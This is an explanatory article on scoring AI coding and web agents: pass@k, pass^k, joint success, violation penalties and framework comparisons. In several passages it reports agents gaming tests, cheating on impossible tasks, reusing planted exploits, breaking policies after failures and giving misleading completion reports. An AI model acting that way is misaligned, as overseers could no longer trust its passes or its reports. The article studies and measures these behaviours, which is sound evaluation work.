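Suppose an agent succeeds in two of five runs. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three contain no successes, six contain one, and one contains two. So seven of the ten pairs include at least one success.

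| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 3/5 = 40% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 2 | 1 − 3/10 = 70% | 1/10 = 10% |
| 3 | 1 − 1/10 = 90% | 0/10 = 0% |

A simpler calculation treats the observed 40% as the true success rate, but its estimates are biased. It gives 1 − 0.6² = 64% for pass@2 and 0.4² = 16% for pass^2. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that this calculation underestimates pass@k on average. The calculation also overestimates pass^k for k above 1.

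The estimates for a single task are still very uncertain. In the example, pass^3 is zero because the agent succeeded only twice, but an agent with a true success rate of 40% would succeed three times in a row 6.4% of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly warns that failing or succeeding on every run doesn't establish that the true chance of success is zero or one.

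Both formulas also assume that the attempts don't affect each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this assumption fails if an earlier attempt changes something outside the agent's workspace, such as a shared database. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a different mistake, counting the test cases for one submission as separate attempts. A patch that passes two of five tests is one failed attempt, and the two passes don't show how often the agent would succeed if it started again.

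A benchmark reports the average of these estimates across its tasks, which can't be calculated from the overall success rate alone. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) reports five runs of one agent on each of 89 command-line tasks, with an overall success rate of 62.2%. If every task had the same 62.2% chance of success, the agent would solve 99% of them at least once and 9% of them all five times. The actual figures were 78.7% and 43.8%. The agent solved 39 tasks every time and 19 never (including nine that Sen skipped as infeasible and counted as failures), so retrying could have changed the result on only the other 31.

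### How the leader can change

IDE-Bench gave 15 models five attempts at each of 80 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass@1, but GPT 5.2 had the highest pass@5. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) covers newer models, and there too, which model came second depended on whether the score counted one attempt or several. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading a program through successive versions, and the agent has to complete every step, building on its own earlier code.

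| Benchmark | Model | Success per attempt | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDE-Bench (5 attempts) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| IDE-Bench (5 attempts) | GPT 5.2 | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Multi-step SWE (4 attempts) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Multi-step SWE (4 attempts) | Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% |

On IDE-Bench, Sonnet solved only one additional task with four more attempts, while GPT 5.2 solved eight. Sonnet's lead on pass@1 was two tasks, so it may be due to chance. These are early-2026 results for models that have since been superseded, and they are weak evidence of which company's current agent is better.

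On Multi-step SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 led on both measures. Below it, Fable solved 17 tasks at least once and Argon solved 19. But Fable solved each of its tasks in an average of about 2.9 of the four attempts, compared with about 1.5 for Argon. Fable is therefore the better choice for someone who plans to run the agent once. Argon may be slightly better for someone who can run it four times, though a lead of two tasks is weak evidence.

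The ranking can also change between pass@k and pass^k. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang et al., 2026) had agents write code to control a simulated robot, with three attempts at each of 25 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 19 tasks at least once in the benchmark's own agent framework and 14 in Claude Code. But it solved 7 tasks all three times in the benchmark's framework and 9 in Claude Code. Again, the two-task difference could easily be chance.

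### What extra attempts cost

Solving a task once in four attempts helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked, and the agent's own report is a poor guide. Zeng and colleagues found that when agents reported a step as complete and mentioned no problems, the step failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% across all steps. A user who relied on these reports would often stop retrying too early.

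*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends calculating cost per success by dividing the total cost, including failed attempts and human review, by the number of successes. The CodeActionBench results show why including review matters. Gemini 3.6 Flash cost $52 for 75 attempts and succeeded 15 times, or $3.47 per success. GPT-6 Astra cost $253 and succeeded 55 times, or $4.60 per success.

Gemini is cheaper per success before review costs are included, but Astra is cheaper if checking an attempt costs more than about 31 cents. A user would have to check an average of five Gemini attempts to find one success, but fewer than 1.4 Astra attempts. Astra also solved 22 different tasks at least once, while Gemini solved eight, so many tasks would remain unsolved however many of Gemini's attempts the user checked.

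### Retrying until the tests pass

For ordinary coding work, a program can do much of this checking by running the tests. It can restart the agent after each failure and stop at the first patch that passes, but it will stop there even if the patch violates a constraint.

Suppose agent A produces a clean pass in 40% of tries, a violating pass in 20% and a failure in 40%. For agent B, the figures are 55%, 2% and 43%. Each agent gets up to three independent tries per task.

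| Tries allowed | A: all passes | A: clean passes | B: all passes | B: clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 56.0% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 62.4% | 92.0% | 88.8% |

After three tries, the pass rates are less than two points apart, but B has 26 points more clean passes. If f is the chance of failure on each try, the calculation for k tries is:

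all passes = 1 − f^k

clean passes = conditional compliance × (1 − f^k)

Two thirds of A's passes are clean, so it passes ⅔ × 93.6% = 62.4% of tasks cleanly. Retrying raises the pass rate but doesn't change the share of passes that are clean, so even with unlimited tries A could pass at most 66.7% of tasks cleanly, while B could reach 96.5%.

A first-try pass rate doesn't reveal constraint violations either. A passes more often than B on the first try (60% against 57%), even though a third of A's first-try passes break a constraint. SWE-Gate gave each agent one attempt per task, so all 221 of its violating passes were first attempts.

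If the program could also check the constraint and restart the agent after a violating pass, clean passes within three tries would rise to 78.4% for A and 90.9% for B.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same kind of limit for hidden bugs. They had models write many solutions to short Python problems, accepted those that passed the ordinary tests, then ran much more thorough tests on them. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. Some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The faulty solutions also followed the prompt's naming conventions less well, so hidden bugs and broken constraints tended to occur together.

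Their results suggest that the calculation for A and B may be too optimistic, because tasks that need more tries tend to be harder and more prone to false passes. Suppose A's results come from equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. On each try at an easy task, A has a 70% chance of a clean pass, a 10% chance of a violating pass and a 20% chance of failure. On each try at a hard task, the chances are 10%, 30% and 60%. The overall first-try figures are still 40%, 20% and 40%. But after three tries, only 53.2% of tasks end in a clean pass instead of 62.4%, because most of the retries go to hard tasks, where A usually passes by breaking a constraint.

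### When failure changes what the agent does next

The calculation also assumes the agent behaves the same way on every try. This is reasonable when each run starts from scratch, but an agent whose context shows that it has failed may be more likely to take a shortcut that raises its score.

Suppose B learns that its first try failed, and its later tries then have a 40% chance of a clean pass, 30% of a violating pass and 30% of failure. After up to three tries, its pass rate is 96.1%, up from 92.0% with independent tries. But its clean passes fall from 88.8% to 77.4% and its violating passes rise from 3.2% to 18.8%, which could not have been predicted from its first-attempt results.

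*ImpossibleBench* provides some evidence of this effect. Allowing several submissions with feedback, instead of one, raised the average cheating rate on its contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. It also helped with honest work, raising the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. Most of the cheating didn't depend on repeated failure, since models already cheated about a third of the time with a single submission.

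Letting agents stop and flag a task for a human can reduce cheating. In another test with repeated submissions, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Current models may respond differently, since Luo and colleagues found lower violation rates for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

An agent that remembers its earlier tries may also repeat a shortcut once it has found one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had three models play series of text games that contained a planted exploit. The models often played several games before first using the exploit, but almost always used it again afterward. This pattern may be due more to discovering the exploit than to frustration at losing. Either way, the tries aren't independent, so neither pass@k nor the calculation for A and B applies directly.

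### Violations in discarded tries

A final score usually counts only the accepted patch, but the agent may also have broken constraints in the tries that failed. Suppose half of agent A's failed tries include a violation. With up to three independent tries, the accepted patch breaks a constraint on 31.2% of tasks, but at least one try breaks one on 49.6%.

Restoring the repository undoes forbidden edits to its files, but it doesn't restore a deleted customer database or recall an email. Someone who lets an agent retry outside a sandbox therefore needs to count violations in every try. Violations can be common in failed runs. *SWE-Marathon* examined 526 failures that it attributed to the agent rather than to technical faults and classified 15.4% as reward hacking. This included 24 of 42 failures for GPT-5.5 in a framework called Terminus, but none for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

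pass@k ignores these failed tries as long as another one succeeds. pass^k is stricter, since a single failure counts against the agent, but it detects a violation only if the success check does. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in τ-bench could return a customer's order without asking for confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy, and still count as successful. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, counts an attempt as successful only if the agent makes exactly the required changes and no incorrect ones. That would catch an unwanted refund, but probably not a missing confirmation, which leaves no incorrect change behind.

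## How should success, first-attempt and violation results be combined?

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 70% of a benchmark's tasks and breaks a constraint on 40%. A programmer who wants patches that work and follow instructions needs to know how often the agent does both on the same task. The programmer can't calculate this from the two percentages, because the violations could be mostly on tasks the agent solved or mostly on tasks it failed.

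### What two separate figures leave open

Let P be the pass rate, V the share of all tasks on which the agent breaks a constraint, and J the joint success rate, which counts only passes without a violation. Passes with a violation count towards both P and V.

Out of 100 tasks, this agent has 70 passes and 40 violations. If every violation falls on a pass, only 30 clean passes remain. If as many violations as possible fall on failures, they use up all 30 failures, the other 10 still fall on passes, and 60 clean passes remain. In general,

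max(0, P − V) ≤ J ≤ min(P, 1 − V)

If an agent passes 70% of tasks and commits no violation on 60%, multiplying the two rates gives 42%. That is the share of tasks passed without a violation only if violations are equally common among passed and failed tasks.

Zhu and colleagues use a bound of this kind for ANCHOR. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 43.6% of the tasks and completed the full checklist on 19.0% of them, so it must have solved at least 24.6% of them without full compliance. Its joint success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 19.0%.

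Multiplying the separate figures gives a good estimate for some agents and a poor one for others. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeSafe-Bench*, tested 13 agents on websites, phones and simulated robots, and published all four outcomes for each. Two of the models planned tasks for a simulated robot:

| Model | Succeeded | Stayed safe | Succeeded safely | Product of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
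| RoboBrain 2.0 | 55.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 57.8% | 31.1% | 26.1% | 17.9% |

Qwen succeeded safely more often than RoboBrain, because many of RoboBrain's safe runs were failures. Someone who saw only the first two columns would probably prefer RoboBrain, which is five points safer and almost as successful.

Separate figures are still useful to a researcher who wants to improve one of them, but they need to be reported with a third figure, W, the share of tasks that end in a violating pass. The clean passes are then P − W, the violating failures are V − W, and the remaining tasks are clean failures.

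### Three agents and three winners

Suppose three agents attempt the same 100 tasks.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | P | **80%** | 65% | 40% |
| Violating passes | W | 30% | 8% | **2%** |
| Joint success | P − W | 50% | **57%** | 38% |
| Conditional compliance | (P − W) / P | 62.5% | 87.7% | **95.0%** |

A has the most passes, B the most clean passes, and C the highest share of passes that are clean. All three results are valid, but they measure different things, so the choice between them depends on what someone intends to do with the patches.

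### Joint success

Joint success suits anyone who would reject a patch that breaks a constraint. It requires no weights, and an agent can't raise it by doing nothing, because only passed tasks count. SWE-Gate uses it as its main measure, and other benchmarks have it under different names.

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call it completion under policy. They gave web agents 375 tasks in three business applications, with rules such as asking for confirmation before deleting a customer record. If C_t is 1 when the agent completes task t and 0 when it doesn't, and n_t is the number of rules it breaks along the way, then over T tasks

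completion under policy = (1/T) × Σ C_t × [n_t = 0]

where the square bracket equals 1 if the agent broke no rules and 0 otherwise. Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% under policy, so about 38% of their completions broke at least one rule.

*AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula. It tests whether agents can organise specialist knowledge, such as chemical databases and software access rules, in a way that helps them solve tasks. A success is "valid" if there was no committed violation, meaning a forbidden change that took effect. If the system blocks the agent's forbidden request, the success still counts. This makes sense for measuring damage, but an agent that repeatedly tries forbidden actions and is blocked scores the same as one that never tries.

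In that benchmark, the valid success rate was always within 0.4 percentage points of the ordinary success rate. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the two rates could differ in only 2 of the 16 task groups. A joint success rate covers only the constraints that the benchmark checks, and only where the agent has a chance to break them. In SWE-Team-Bench, for example, Wang and colleagues define compliant success as a working fix that also follows the rules on files and approvals. A separate workflow measure covers required reviews and tests, so a team can achieve compliant success without them.

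Shao and colleagues also calculate cost per success counting only valid successes, which can change which agent looks cheaper. If every attempt in the three-agent example costs $1, a pass costs $1.25 from A and $1.54 from B, but a clean pass costs $2.00 from A and $1.75 from B.

A less obvious weakness of joint success is that it counts a violating pass the same as a failure. An agent with 50 clean passes and 50 failures has the same joint success rate as A, 50%. The tests flag all 50 of that agent's failures, but 30 of A's patches pass the tests while violating constraints, and these would go into the project unless someone checked the constraints separately.

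### Conditional compliance

Conditional compliance is useful for judging a patch that has already passed the tests, but it's a poor way to choose an agent. An agent that passed only one of 100 tasks would score 100% if that one patch violated no constraints.

This happens in practice to a milder degree. In Levy and colleagues' tests, the WebVoyager agent had the lowest completion rate (12.8%) and the lowest rate of completion under policy (10.3%). But about 80% of its completions were compliant, compared with about 58% for the WorkArena agent, which completed twice as many tasks. Levy and colleagues explain that WebVoyager rarely got far enough for the rules to apply. In BeSafe-Bench's robot-planning tasks, 45% of InternVL3.5's successes were safe, compared with 38% of GPT-5's, but GPT-5 had four times as many safe successes.

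Conditional compliance also compares agents on different tasks. C's 40 passes may be on the easiest tasks, where constraints may also be easier to keep. B might do just as well on those 40 and have a lower overall figure only because it also solved harder ones. Comparing compliance on the tasks that both agents passed would remove this problem but leave a smaller sample.

### Zero for a serious breach

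Most projects have a few rules that they won't bend and many preferences that they will. FrontierCode's scoring reflects this. The maintainers of each project divide their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and non-blockers, such as readability. They also give each criterion a weight. As Cognition describes the rule, a patch that fails any blocker gets zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets:

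score = 0 if any blocker fails; otherwise, weight of criteria met / weight of all criteria

Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker. Blockers can cover scope and code quality as well as correctness, so this measure is closer to a joint success rate than to an ordinary pass rate.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) argue in *Beyond Task Completion* that a success involving a violation should score zero. They object to letting good performance in one area make up for a violation in another, because a business couldn't accept an unauthorized refund, however politely the agent handled the customer. They re-scored three models on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and cancelled any success that failed one of six checks. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one. The share of tasks on which a model succeeded in all four attempts fell from 18–58%,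 depending on the model and the type of task, to 2–24%. The ranking of the models also changed.

Those numbers depend on the choice of checks. One of the six is whether the agent answered every direct question or explained why it hadn't, so an overlooked question could cancel a success just as an unauthorised refund would. GPT-5 judged all six, including for its own runs, and wrongly finding a violation on any of them would also cancel a success.

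Even a maintainer can find it difficult to decide what counts as serious. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that the program should use for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and then printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical for now, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the remaining lines would not follow. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch gets zero, the same as no patch, though another maintainer might have merged it with a comment.

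In the three-agent example, suppose that 5 of A's 30 violating passes and 4 of B's 8 break a blocker. If minor violations are not penalised, A leads B by 75% to 61%. If 20 of A's violating passes break a blocker instead of 5, B leads by 61% to 60%. The agents' behaviour could be the same in both cases, with only the severity labels changed.

### A price for each violating pass

Instead of treating violations as either fatal or harmless, a score can charge a price, λ, for each violating pass:

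score = P − λW

At λ = 0 this is the pass rate. At λ = 1 it is joint success, because a violating pass then scores zero. A value between 0 and 1 gives a violating pass partial credit, perhaps because the violation is easy to fix. A value above 1 treats a violating pass as worse than a failure.

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **80** | 65 | 40 |
| 0.5 | **65** | 61 | 39 |
| 1 | 50 | **57** | 38 |
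| 3 | −10 | **41** | 34 |
| 5 | −70 | 25 | **30** |

B overtakes A at λ ≈ 0.68, where 80 − 30λ = 65 − 8λ. C overtakes B at λ ≈ 4.2, where 65 − 8λ = 40 − 2λ.

It's easier to choose λ in terms of time or money. If each pass saves a programmer an hour, λ is the average number of hours it takes to find and repair a violation. A is the best choice if the average violation takes less than 41 minutes, B if it takes between 41 minutes and a little over four hours, and C if it takes longer. A stray edit to another file might take five minutes to undo, but a change that breaks other companies' software could take days, so even a small chance of one can raise the average a lot.

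### Who should set the weights, and when?

The people who deal with the consequences of violations are best placed to set λ, and should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, the maker of any of the three agents could find a reasonable-sounding λ that ranks its agent first. Zhu and colleagues also recommend fixing any weights before comparing systems, and suggest basing them on the documented priorities of a particular deployment.

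Users of a public benchmark have different costs, so no single λ will suit them all. Its developers can instead publish P and W, along with the values of λ at which the ranking changes. A company can then see that B is its best choice without knowing whether its λ is 1.5 or 3.

The same problem occurs within a compliance score that combines many constraints. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, check an agent's sequence of tool calls against formal rules, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". Their score is

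compliance = 1 − (weight of broken constraints / weight of all constraints)

They acknowledge that the formal method does not determine the weights, even though the weights strongly affect the score. Equal weights worked badly because one early arithmetic error could fail every later check that depended on the incorrect result. They therefore gave less weight to exact values and about 73% of the weight to the order and number of calls.

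This doesn't fully solve the problem, because one mistake can still break several rules. Their benchmark has rules for the overall order of calls and for the order within pairs of calls, and the same errors tended to break both. The pairwise rules accounted for 55–77% of the weight that models lost. The penalty for a mistake therefore depends on how many rules cover it, as well as on their weights.

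An unweighted average also involves a choice of weights, because it gives more influence to the most common kinds of constraint. ANCHOR has 512 constraints on workflow and only 49 on security, so an agent that broke every security constraint and kept all the others would satisfy 98.3% of the total. Zhu and colleagues point out that these frequencies come from how they built the benchmark and don't measure what matters to engineers. As one alternative, they suggest averaging the categories equally, which would give security a tenth of the total. This is also a weighting, and a team might want security to count for more or less.

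Elkoussy and Perez also train a model with a reward that gives half its weight to compliance, a quarter to the right answer and a quarter to staying close to a reference sequence of calls. A wrong answer can earn up to 77.5% of the reward. Partial credit is useful in training because the model can learn from getting some of the steps right. On a leaderboard, the same formula could rank an agent that follows procedure but gets the wrong answer above one that solves the task.

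### Minimum compliance, then success

Some organisations have a limit on violations that they can't exceed in return for a higher pass rate, such as a contractual cap on the share of non-compliant changes. They can exclude every agent below a minimum level of compliance and rank the rest by pass rate.

With a minimum conditional compliance of 85%, A drops out and B ranks first. At 90%, only C qualifies. At 60%, all three qualify and A ranks first despite its 30 violating passes, because the rule ignores compliance once an agent has met the minimum.

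It can also exclude an agent because of a small chance difference. B's conditional compliance is 57 out of 65, or 87.7%. If that is its true rate, it would still fall below 85% in about a quarter of repeated sets of 65 passes. An organisation using this rule should therefore test agents on more tasks, or require them to clear the minimum by some margin.

*EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of 77 digital work tasks, applies a similar rule within each task. To pass, an agent needs an overall score of at least 85% and a score of at least 3 on every component. Because of the second requirement, an agent that fails seriously on one part of a task does not pass, even if the rest of its work is excellent.

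### Pareto comparison

In a Pareto comparison, one agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This requires no weights or minimums. Anyone who cares only about those measures can discard the dominated agent.

None of the three agents dominates another on pass rate and violating passes, because agents with more passes also have more violating passes. But B dominates A on clean passes and violating passes, with 57 clean passes to A's 50 and 8 violating passes to A's 30. This second comparison assumes that a violating pass is worth no more than a failure (λ is at least 1). Anyone who accepts that assumption can rule out A without choosing a specific value of λ.

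A Pareto comparison may rule out very few agents, especially with many measures. It can also keep an agent that nobody should choose if each violating pass carries a fixed penalty λ. Suppose agent D passes 50% of tasks, with violating passes on 7% of tasks. No other agent dominates it, because B has slightly more violating passes and C has fewer passes. But B scores higher than D for any λ below 15, and C scores higher for any λ above 2, so D is never the best.

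### The length of the checklist

All of these rules need a definition of a clean pass. The strictest one requires the agent to keep every constraint, which makes the result depend on how many there are. If an agent keeps each constraint 90% of the time, and its violations are independent, the chance of keeping all n is 0.9^n:

| Constraints per task | Chance of keeping all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
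| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

Real violations aren't independent. The agent could be fully compliant on as many as 90% of tasks if it violates all ten constraints on the same tasks, or on none if each violation falls on a different task. As with the pass and violation rates, the separate averages don't determine how often the agent meets every constraint.

Levy and colleagues found a large effect of this kind, with completion under policy falling from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while ordinary completion barely changed. They conclude that agents lack robust ways to handle several rules at once, but much of the fall could come from the number of rules alone. If agents complete about 24% of tasks whatever the number of rules, 18.2% completion under one rule means they follow that rule in about three quarters of completions. If they followed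 each of five rules independently at that rate, completion under policy would be about 6%, slightly below the observed 7.1%. Zhu and colleagues similarly warn that lower full compliance on ANCHOR's longer checklists doesn't by itself show that agents have difficulty coordinating constraints.

All-or-nothing scoring is therefore safer for comparing agents on the same tasks than for comparing benchmarks. A joint success rate of 40% on SWE-Gate, which has one constraint per task, could reflect worse compliance than a rate of 10% on ANCHOR, which has eight.

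The other problem is that ANCHOR's strict measure ignores severity and counts a missing report item the same as a broken interface. This is reasonable for measuring how often the agent did everything it was told, but it's a poor predictor of how much trouble the agent will cause. A benchmark that reports strict compliance should therefore also show which kinds of constraint the agent broke.

### Adding first attempts

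Any of these measures can describe either the first attempt or the final result after retries. First-attempt joint success is the share of tasks on which the first attempt passes the tests and satisfies every measured constraint. It matters most to someone who will run the agent only once or has to check each attempt by hand.

Suppose the results for A, B and C are final results, after up to three tries per task, and the first attempts went as follows.

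| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt passes | **48%** | 38% | 39% |
| First-attempt violating passes | 18% | 5% | **2%** |
| First-attempt joint success | 30% | 33% | **37%** |
| Final joint success | 50% | **57%** | 38% |

C now has the highest first-attempt joint success, although it was last on final joint success. It gains almost nothing from retrying, while B gains 24 points. B is still the better choice if retries take little time and money and a program can check the results.

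A joint success rate has to be calculated from passes and violations in the same attempts. Subtracting A's first-attempt violating passes (18%) from its final pass rate (80%) gives 62%, but the correct rate is 30% for first attempts and 50% for final results.

Levy and colleagues' results show how much information a benchmark can lose by omitting first attempts. They counted a task as successful if any of three attempts succeeded, which gave an agent called AWM a completion-under-policy rate of 20%. AWM completed only 5.0% of tasks within the rules on all three attempts. The equivalent figures for WebVoyager are 10.3% and 2.0%. Each agent's success rate on a typical single attempt should fall between its two figures. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which agent is more likely to complete a task within the rules on its first attempt.

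Averaging several runs of each task gives a more reliable estimate of what one attempt achieves. FrontierCode does this with five runs at each reasoning setting, but it then reports each model's best setting, which may favor models with more settings. The same runs can also give pass@k or pass^k for clean passes if the formula counts only clean passes as successes.

### Violations in failed attempts

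Pass rate, joint success, conditional compliance and P − λW all leave out what happens in failed attempts. On BeSafe-Bench's web tasks, GPT-5 succeeded safely on 9.6%, succeeded unsafely on 14.9%, and failed while acting unsafely on another 60%. A measure based only on successes would therefore not count four fifths of its unsafe runs. These tasks deliberately create opportunities for unsafe behaviour, so such failures are presumably less common in ordinary use.

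Counting failures can overturn the conclusion that a strict user should choose C. Suppose that the final attempt broke a constraint in 5 of A's 20 failures, 7 of B's 35 and 24 of C's 60. In total, A then broke constraints on 35 tasks, B on 15 and C on 26. If a violation costs the same whether or not the agent passes, the score becomes P − λV:

- A: 80 − 35λ
- B: 65 − 15λ
- C: 40 − 26λ

B now beats C at every λ, because it has both more passes and fewer violations.

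A violation in a failed attempt may do almost no harm inside a sandbox and a great deal outside one, so it shouldn't always carry the same penalty as a violation in a successful attempt. Violations in failed attempts need their own figure so that users can decide how much to count them, and whether to include violations in tries that the agent later replaced.

### Should there be one headline number?

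People will rank agents even if a benchmark's developers don't combine the results. Without an agreed combination, they will probably use the pass rate, which is the most familiar figure. Publishing several figures doesn't guarantee that readers will see them all. Cognition reports both a pass rate and a score for FrontierCode, but Epoch AI's chart of version 1.1 shows only the score. Levy and colleagues also argue that completion under policy is a good single target because it penalises agents for both excessive caution and recklessness.

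A single number averages over differences that may matter more than the ranking. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested a baseline agent on ST-WebAgentBench tasks in two applications. Overall, the agent completed 17.5% of tasks, and 14.2% while following policy, which suggests that it usually followed the rules. In GitLab, where programmers manage code, both figures were 17.4%. In SuiteCRM, where companies manage customer records, it completed 20.5% of tasks but only 5.1% while following policy. The overall result would mislead a company that wanted the agent for customer records.

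First-attempt joint success is probably the best headline if there has to be one. It has a plain meaning, doesn't reward inaction, and doesn't depend on how many retries the developers allowed. It still assumes that a violating pass is worth exactly as much as a failure, so it needs the other outcomes next to it. For the three agents, a minimal table would look like this, with the last row adding the tries that the agents replaced:

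| Share of tasks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First attempt: clean pass** | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| Final: clean pass | 50% | 57% | 38% |
| Final: violating pass | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| Final: clean failure | 15% | 28% | 36% |
| Final: violating failure | 5% | 7% | 24% |
| Violation in any try | 43% | 19% | 28% |

The percentages for the four final outcomes add up to 100%, and a reader can use them to calculate the final pass rate, joint success, conditional compliance and the score at any λ.

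The table also needs a note on how many tasks and attempts it covers, how many constraints each task had, how often those constraints applied, and which violations were serious. The note should include how the developers detected violations, since a judge's errors affect every row. It should also include the uncertainty in the results. With 100 tasks, B's three-point lead over A on first attempts could easily be due to chance, as could C's four-point lead over B.

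## Is it fair to compare agent frameworks on one shared model?

If two agents differ in both framework and model, a gap in their pass rates doesn't show whether the framework or the model caused it. Running both frameworks on the same model rules out differences between models. Any remaining gap must come from the frameworks, chance, or something else in the set-up.

Comparing frameworks on one shared model also helps with a common practical decision. A company that has already chosen a model, perhaps because of price or a contract, only needs to know which framework works best with it.

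But the other conditions may still be unequal, and the framework that wins on one model may lose on another.

### When the best framework depends on the model

Suppose frameworks X and Y each run on two models, with these pass rates:

| | Framework X | Framework Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 72% | 60% | 66% |
| Model 2 | 42% | 50% | 46% |
| Average | 57% | 55% | 56% |

Framework X leads by 12 points on model 1, and framework Y leads by 8 points on model 2. A researcher who used only one of the models would find a clear winner, but which framework won would depend on the model.

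Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, use a standard formula to separate these effects. The score of model m in framework h on run r is

y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr

- μ is the average of all the scores.
- α_m is the main effect of the model, which is its average across frameworks minus μ.
- β_h is the main effect of the framework, which is its average across models minus μ.
- γ_mh is the interaction, the amount by which a pair's average differs from what the two main effects predict.
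- ε_mhr is the difference between one run and its pair's average.

In the example, μ is 56, model 1 has a main effect of +10 and X has a main effect of +1, so the predicted score for model 1 in X is 67%. The actual score is 72%, so the interaction is +5. It is also +5 for model 2 in Y, and −5 for the other two pairs.

The squared effects, summed over the four pairs, are 400 for the models, 4 for the frameworks and 100 for the interaction. So the models account for 79% of the variation, the frameworks for 1% and the interaction for 20%. X is only two points better than Y on average, but the better framework for a given model leads by 8 or 12 points.

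The example treats the pass rates as exact. A real experiment with only one run per pair couldn't separate the interaction from chance variation, so it needs to run each pair more than once.

Wang and colleagues ran five models in five frameworks, three times each, on 107 medical tasks such as finding facts in patient records. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the framework for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between runs for 18%. These shares may be different for coding tasks.

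### Does changing the framework matter more than a rerun?

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested this by running seven models in three coding-agent frameworks, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also reran every model in at least one framework with nothing changed. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators expected to take more than an hour. Four also attempted a larger set, of which 445 tasks could be scored. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs those using DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts.

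On the hard tasks, a rerun switched a median of 13% of tasks between pass and fail. Changing the framework also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%.

No framework was consistently best. Each of the three had the highest pass rate on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, the frameworks were within 1.5 points of one another on the hard tasks. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

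Even with equal numbers of changed outcomes, the frameworks could still differ if each reliably solved different tasks. Liu and Han checked for this in the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, two frameworks got different results on the same task in both runs. The same framework solved the task both times in 5 of those cases, about what chance would produce, though 12 cases is a small sample.

There were two notable exceptions to the general pattern:

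| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, larger set, one run | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hard tasks, two runs | 24 and 23 passes | 21 and 20 passes | 27 and 27 passes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set, two runs | 82.7% and 84.0% | 82.7% and 80.9% | 82.9% and 84.3% |

OpenCode trailed the other two frameworks by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That lead was the largest of 21 differences on those tasks, so chance probably inflated it. It shrank to less than two points on the larger set.

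The last row also shows why reruns matter. In the first run, the three frameworks were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that someone with only that run would have reported as an effect of the framework. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

### Why OpenCode fell behind on one model

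OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B likely comes from a limit of about 32,000 tokens on a single response. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The model sometimes hit this limit while it was still reasoning. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't. On the larger set, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended when a response was cut off. All but one of them failed, and in 32 the agent had not changed any files. Claude Code had responses cut off in 52 attempts, but only one attempt ended for that reason.

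Liu and Han ran two tests of this explanation, and both gave it weak support. Raising the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks increased OpenCode's passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). On 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed in this way or without changing any files, a prompt to continue raised the pass rate from 58.5% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

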